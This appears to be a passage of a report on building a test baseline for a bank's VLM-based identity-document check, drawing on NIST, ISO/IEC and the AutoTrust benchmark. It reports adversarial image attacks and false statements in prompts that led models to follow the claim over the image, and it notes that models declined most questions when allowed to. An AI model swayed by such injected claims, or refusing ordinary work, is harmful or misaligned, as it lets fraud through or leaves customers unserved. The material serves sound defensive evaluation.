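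For the document check, testers who didn't help build the system could get a fixed amount of time, say 200 hours, at each level of access. Some of their methods should be new to the developer. Grother's slides on morphs, single images that blend two people's faces, show why. Software that examines only the suspect image can learn to detect morphs from a familiar generator, but it doesn't generalise to new methods. Comparing that image with a live photograph works on a wider range of morphs. The testers can run the same attacks on the bank's existing check for comparison. The bank should set the pass mark with its insurer or anyone else who bears the loss, because the tolerable success rate for attacks depends on how much a fraudulent account costs.

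The ISO/IEC standard covers only attacks at the capture device and explicitly excludes the security of the system as a whole. Grother distinguishes presenting a fake to a trusted camera from feeding a false image into the system digitally. A bank that accepts pictures from applicants' own phones has to test for both kinds of attack.

### What AutoTrust found at two levels of access

*AutoTrust* (Xing, Hua et al., 2024) tests two general-purpose VLMs and four trained for driving on truthfulness, safety, robustness, privacy and fairness. Its benchmark has about 18,000 questions on more than 10,000 road scenes, drawn from eight public datasets. For its attacks on the models, the paper states the attacker's access and effort.

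The attack with full access used the model's gradients to alter the image in ten steps. The transferred attack took 100 steps against a different VLM, Llama 3.2 Vision, and the researchers then showed the altered images to the six models. Neither attack could change a colour value by more than 16 on the scale from 0 to 255. Another test left the image unchanged and put a false statement before the question. The table shows percentage accuracy on DriveLM-NuScenes, one of the datasets.

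| Model | No attack | Transferred attack | Full access | False statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.7 | 75.1 | not tested | 51.8 |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 73.6 | 71.0 | 0.0 | 56.7 |
| DriveLM-Agent | 68.5 | 69.2 | 13.2 | 41.8 |
| DriveLM-Challenge | 62.8 | 60.1 | 32.3 | 60.8 |
| Dolphins | 27.7 | 28.7 | 0.8 | 19.0 |
| EM-VLM4AD | 20.0 | 20.3 | 22.6 | 20.8 |

LLaVA-v1.6 lost less than three points of accuracy under the transferred attack and all of its accuracy under the attack with full access to the model. Calling it "97% robust" or "0% robust" would therefore be badly misleading without naming the attack. GPT-4o-mini looks strong partly because the researchers couldn't run the full-access attack on it.

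Xing and colleagues credit EM-VLM4AD with the best resistance to the attack with full access to the model. But its accuracy stayed between 20% and 23% however the image or text was changed, which is what a model that mostly ignores both would produce. They list as a key finding that smaller models are more fragile under attack, yet EM-VLM4AD is the smallest model of known size. They later contradict this finding for the full-access attack, writing that larger models are weaker against it.

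### Wrong decisions by group

The bank also needs the false acceptance and false rejection rates for each group of applicants, at the threshold it will use. In face recognition, a false match occurs when the system mistakes photographs of two people for the same person, and a false non-match occurs when it fails to recognise the same person in two photographs.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* reports both rates for algorithms that developers submit. To measure false matches, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that the algorithm wrongly matches 3 in 100,000 pairs overall. It then applies that threshold to everyone and compares people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. The results include the best and worst group rates and the ratio between them.

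A single overall rate can hide a large gap between groups. Grother shows one algorithm's false match rates for men aged 20 to 35 at one threshold, where the nominal overall rate was 1 in 33,000. When both men came from the same country, the rate was about 1 in 24,000 for an eastern European country and about 1 in 1,550 for a west African one. The overall rate is much lower than the west African one partly because many random pairs look nothing alike. An impostor with a choice of stolen documents will choose one whose owner resembles him, so the rate for similar people is closer to what the bank faces. People in the group with the high rate are also easier to impersonate.

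The two kinds of error need different remedies. NIST explains that false non-matches depend strongly on image quality, which suffers when, for example, a photograph of a dark-skinned person is underexposed or the camera is at the wrong height. The bank can reduce these errors with better instructions and lighting. False matches differ between groups even in excellent photographs, for instance because the training data had too few people from one group. The bank can do little about that except choose another model or a stricter threshold.

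A stricter threshold normally causes more false non-matches, so the bank needs to see the false match and false non-match rates at the same threshold. NIST's summary table for false non-matches uses different photographs from its table for false matches and a stricter threshold, which gives 1 false match in 100,000, so a buyer can't simply read the two tables together.

Ratios between groups can mislead too. Suppose one algorithm wrongly matches 1 in 1,000,000 pairs in one group and 1 in 50,000 in another, while a second algorithm wrongly matches 1 in 10,000 in both. The first has a ratio of 20 and the second a perfect ratio of 1, but the first is safer because it makes fewer false matches in both groups. NIST considered several summary measures and found none perfectly suited to the purpose, according to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*. The bank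 should therefore publish the rates next to any ratio.

The bank can get a reference result by running NIST-tested face-matching software on the same applications. It can choose the overall threshold, but a regulator should limit the gap in error rates between groups, because the bank barely notices the harm to an honest applicant who can't open an account.

### How many trials it takes

Very low error rates require large tests. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that would make this chance 5%:

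$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A system that makes no false acceptances in 300 trials could still have a false acceptance rate of 1%. The table gives the number of trials needed for stronger claims. Each of the 14 groups consists of people of one sex born in one of seven regions.

| Claim about the false-acceptance rate | Failures seen | Trials needed |
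|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 3,000 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 30,000 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 1 | about 47,000 |
| Below 1 in 10,000, shown separately for 14 groups | 0 | 420,000 |
| The same, with 95% confidence in all 14 claims together | 0 | about 790,000 |

The last row is larger because, with 14 separate bounds that each have a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is about even. Grouping by sex and region may also not be detailed enough. NIST (2019) notes in its report on demographic effects that women over 65 often have the highest false match rates. Splitting each group into five age groups brings the total to 70 groups and 2.1 million trials.

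Face-matching tests can reach such numbers because a computer can pair every photograph with every other. NIST lists millions of comparisons for single groups. But the pairs aren't independent, so $3/n$ understates the true uncertainty. If 1,000 people yield 499,500 pairs, each person appears in 999 of them, and one person with a common sort of face may cause many of the false matches.

Tests with physical forgeries are much slower. At one presentation a minute, 30,000 trials take 500 hours and 420,000 take 7,000 hours. The bank could reasonably require the strict bound only for ordinary impostors, since software can run those trials, and use a separate, smaller test for each kind of forgery. False rejections are more frequent, so measuring their rate takes fewer trials. About 3,000 genuine applications per group are enough to measure a rate of 2% to within half a percentage point.

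### Why the bound does not cover an adversary

The bound of $3/n$ holds only if future inputs come from the same source as the test inputs. An adversary who searches for failures breaks that condition. Suppose the model accepts one unusual type of forgery, which makes up one in a million of the forgeries a tester might produce at random. A test of 30,000 random forgeries has about a 3% chance of including it, so the test will probably record no failures. The bank can then correctly state that random forgeries succeed less than once in 10,000 tries, even though an attacker who finds the unusual type will succeed almost every time.

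More random trials help very little, because even after hundreds of thousands of presentations, the error rates wouldn't carry over to the next new material. ISO/IEC notes that the material, thickness, age and moisture of an artificial fingerprint all affect the result, so testers can easily define tens of thousands of kinds from current materials.

If testers run the same attack procedure 300 times, with independent starting points and the same budget, and it never succeeds, then its success rate is less than about 1%. That figure applies to an attacker with those methods and that budget, and doesn't limit how often a cleverer attacker might succeed. The bank therefore has to report how hard the testers searched alongside the error rate, and plan for a failure by limiting what a new account can do in its first weeks.

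### Whether the decision depends on the images

Checking whether the model relies on the images is simpler here than for general questions, because the right answer after a swap is known. The bank takes genuine applications that the model accepts and changes one item at a time, substituting another person's live photograph, another person's document, or a different date of birth in the claim. The model should reject or refer each changed application.

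The test compares the model's acceptance rates before and after the change. Suppose the model accepts 95% of genuine applications, but 2% when the face is changed and 60% when the birth date is changed. It clearly uses the face, but it often misses a changed date. The substitute face should come from someone of the same sex, age and region, or the test will be too easy. The pass mark can be the bank's ordinary limit on false acceptances, since anyone who submits another person's document is an impostor.

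Written claims need a separate test because the applicant controls them. *AutoTrust* found that models often followed a false statement in the prompt over the image. On CoVLA-mini, another of its datasets, adding a false statement cut accuracy from 53.0% to 7.3% for DriveLM-Agent, from 69.8% to 26.8% for LLaVA-v1.6 and from 71.7% to 40.0% for GPT-4o-mini. For the bank, testers would write claims that contradict the document and count how often the model's answer matches the claim.

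### Calibration and referral

The bank wants to send doubtful cases to its reviewer, which works only if the model's confidence tracks its accuracy. A model is calibrated if it is right about 90% of the time when it states 90% confidence. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts $n$ decisions into $B$ bins by stated confidence and averages the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\big|$$

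Here $n_b$ is the number of decisions in bin $b$. Suppose the model makes 900 decisions with 99% confidence and gets 97% right, and makes 100 with 70% confidence and gets 60% right. The ECE is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.028, which looks small, but the confident bin contains 27 errors, three times the nine that a calibrated model would make. If the bank refers only the less confident cases, its reviewer won't see those 27.

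The bank can use costs to set the threshold for referral. If a fraudulent account costs it €5,000 and a review costs €5, a review is worth the money whenever the chance of fraud is above 1 in 1,000. The bank therefore needs accurate confidence at the extreme end of the scale, where ECE is not very informative. To check that the error rate among automatic acceptances is below 1 in 1,000, the bank needs at least 3,000 acceptances without an error. It should repeat the check on attacked applications, because a successful forgery may well make the model confident in a wrong answer.

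Xing and colleagues tested confidence by asking each model "Are you sure you accurately answered the question?" Their main score is the share of answers that were either right and sure or wrong and unsure. DriveLM-Challenge came first with 71.2%, although only 35.5% of its answers were right. On one dataset it never answered that it was sure, so its score of 51.5% was simply its error rate. A model can therefore score well by getting most answers wrong and always responding that it is unsure.

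For referral, it is more useful to know whether the "sure" answers are right more often than the others. The next table compares the accuracy of the two groups, calculated from the published averages on the assumption that the models gave the same first answers as in the accuracy test.

| Model | Answers it was sure of | Right when sure | Right when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 99% | 54% | too few to judge |
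| GPT-4o-mini | 65% | 57% | 54% |
| DriveLM-Agent | 70% | 59% | 19% |
| DriveLM-Challenge | 9% | 86% | 30% |

GPT-4o-mini was the most accurate of the six models, but a reviewer who received only its unsure answers would find barely more errors than in a random selection. DriveLM-Agent's uncertainty was a much better guide to its errors, though part of the difference may come from mixing easy and hard datasets. Xing and colleagues write that GPT-4o-mini was the most overconfident, with about 45% of its answers both wrong and sure, but their results table gives that figure for LLaVA-v1.6 and 28% for GPT-4o-mini.

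When the prompt allowed models to decline, GPT-4o-mini abstained on 95% of questions about difficult scenes and LLaVA-v1.6 on 82%, while Dolphins almost never did. Many of those scenes were ordinary pictures with added noise, at a stated level that people would hardly notice. GPT-4o-mini declined 99.7% of the questions about these pictures, although it answered 59.5% of them correctly when the prompt didn't mention declining. The wording of the prompt probably caused most of the abstentions. A bank would gain very little from a model that referred 95% of applications, so the baseline needs a maximum referral rate for genuine applicants as well as an error limit for the rest.

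### Explanations that a reviewer uses

The bank can leave the model's explanations out of its baseline if nobody reads them. If the reviewer sees a heat map meant to show which areas raised the model's suspicion score, the baseline should include a deletion test. Hiding those areas should lower the score more than hiding randomly chosen areas of the same size.

That result concerns the model, but the bank also needs to know whether the map helps the reviewer. It can randomly assign reviewers to see the real map, a map borrowed from another application, or no map. A borrowed map is a harder control than random dots because reviewers can't dismiss it at a glance. If the real map raises correct decisions from 80% to 85%, each group needs about 900 decisions for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. The head of the review team should set the pass mark and require real maps to beat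 both alternatives. The bank should also examine results separately for forgeries that the map fails to mark, because a reassuring map could make reviewers less careful.

### The whole system, after every update

A system can perform badly even when its model and its human reviewer each perform well. Suppose the model receives 1,000 forged applications of one kind. It rejects 900, accepts 10 and refers 90 to the reviewer, who wrongly approves 30. Forty forgeries succeed, three quarters of them through the reviewer. Attackers might even try to get their applications referred if people are easier to fool than the model.

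Grother treats the algorithm and the human as one system for this reason. He considers algorithms far better than people at comparing unfamiliar faces, especially when the person is tired, untrained or short of time. People may be better at ruling out a match when a small feature appears in only one image. The bank should therefore mix known forgeries into the reviewer's normal work and compare the combined result with those of the model alone and the reviewer alone.

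ISO/IEC added a measure of the whole system in 2023. According to ID R&D, which sells biometric software, the measure adds the acceptance rate for attacks to the rejection rate for genuine users. But a system that accepts 1% of attacks and rejects 5% of genuine users gets the same total as one that accepts 5% of attacks and rejects 1% of genuine users, so the bank still needs both rates.

These results apply only to the version of the system that was tested. ISO/IEC warns that even slight changes to hardware or software can make earlier measurements useless. Thresholds don't carry over between algorithms either. Grother used four algorithms to compare two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A score of 0.41 from a 2025 algorithm was a strong match, while 0.56 from a 2014 algorithm was a failed one. A VLM's "90 out of 100" may likewise mean something different after an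 update.

The bank's contract should therefore require notice of each update and access to the old version until the new one has passed. Testers can easily rerun the stored applications, which is harder with many fingerprint systems because their extra sensors produce signals that are difficult to store and replay. Rerunning stored attacks is only a minimum, because testers found them by searching for the old model's weaknesses and have to search again for the new model's. Refusing all updates is also risky, since face recognition has improved greatly since 2017 and Grother lists the use of outdated algorithms as a risk.

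### What carries over to written answers

The three precedents differ in who chooses the inputs and in what counts as a good result.

| | NIST's face recognition tests | ISO/IEC's attack tests | *AutoTrust* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the inputs | Photographs that NIST keeps secret | Fakes that testers make and improve | Public driving data and attack programs |
| Output | A similarity score | Attack detected or missed | Fixed options, or text that GPT-4o rates |
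| Point of comparison | The same overall false match rate for every algorithm | Each kind of attack separately | The best of the six models |
| Pass mark | None; the owner decides | None; it depends on the application | None |

NIST's main lesson is to fix the false-acceptance rate before comparing models. This is difficult with a VLM that writes its score as text. If it gives "95" to a fifth of all applicants, the bank can't set a threshold that separates them, let alone one that admits 1 impostor in 10,000. A service that returns the probability of the word "accept" would offer a finer scale. Grother also stresses that NIST's benchmarks are not a certification, so the bank would still need its own test even if a model ranked first.

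The bank can follow ISO/IEC in reporting results separately for each kind of attack and rating the attacker's effort. Listing the kinds of attack will be harder, because an applicant can phrase a written claim in endless ways. Testing is also harder because the model samples its output randomly, so the same forgery might fail nine times and pass on the tenth.

The models tested in *AutoTrust* are the closest match, and its results give reason for caution about scores for open-ended answers. GPT-4o rated GPT-4o-mini's written answers at 98% of the reference answers' score, and LLaVA-v1.6's at 95%. On questions with fixed options, the same two models answered 56% and 54% correctly. Xing and colleagues infer that VLMs struggle with the fine details of a scene. The gap has several possible causes because the questions differed, but a lenient judge is an obvious one. Their attack tests used only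 questions with fixed options.

The document check can follow their example. A program can score "accept", "reject" or "refer" without a judge. It can count a reply with none of these words as a referral, so that the results include the reviewer's time it would take in practice. The sentence of reasons need not count towards the pass mark unless a reviewer relies on it.
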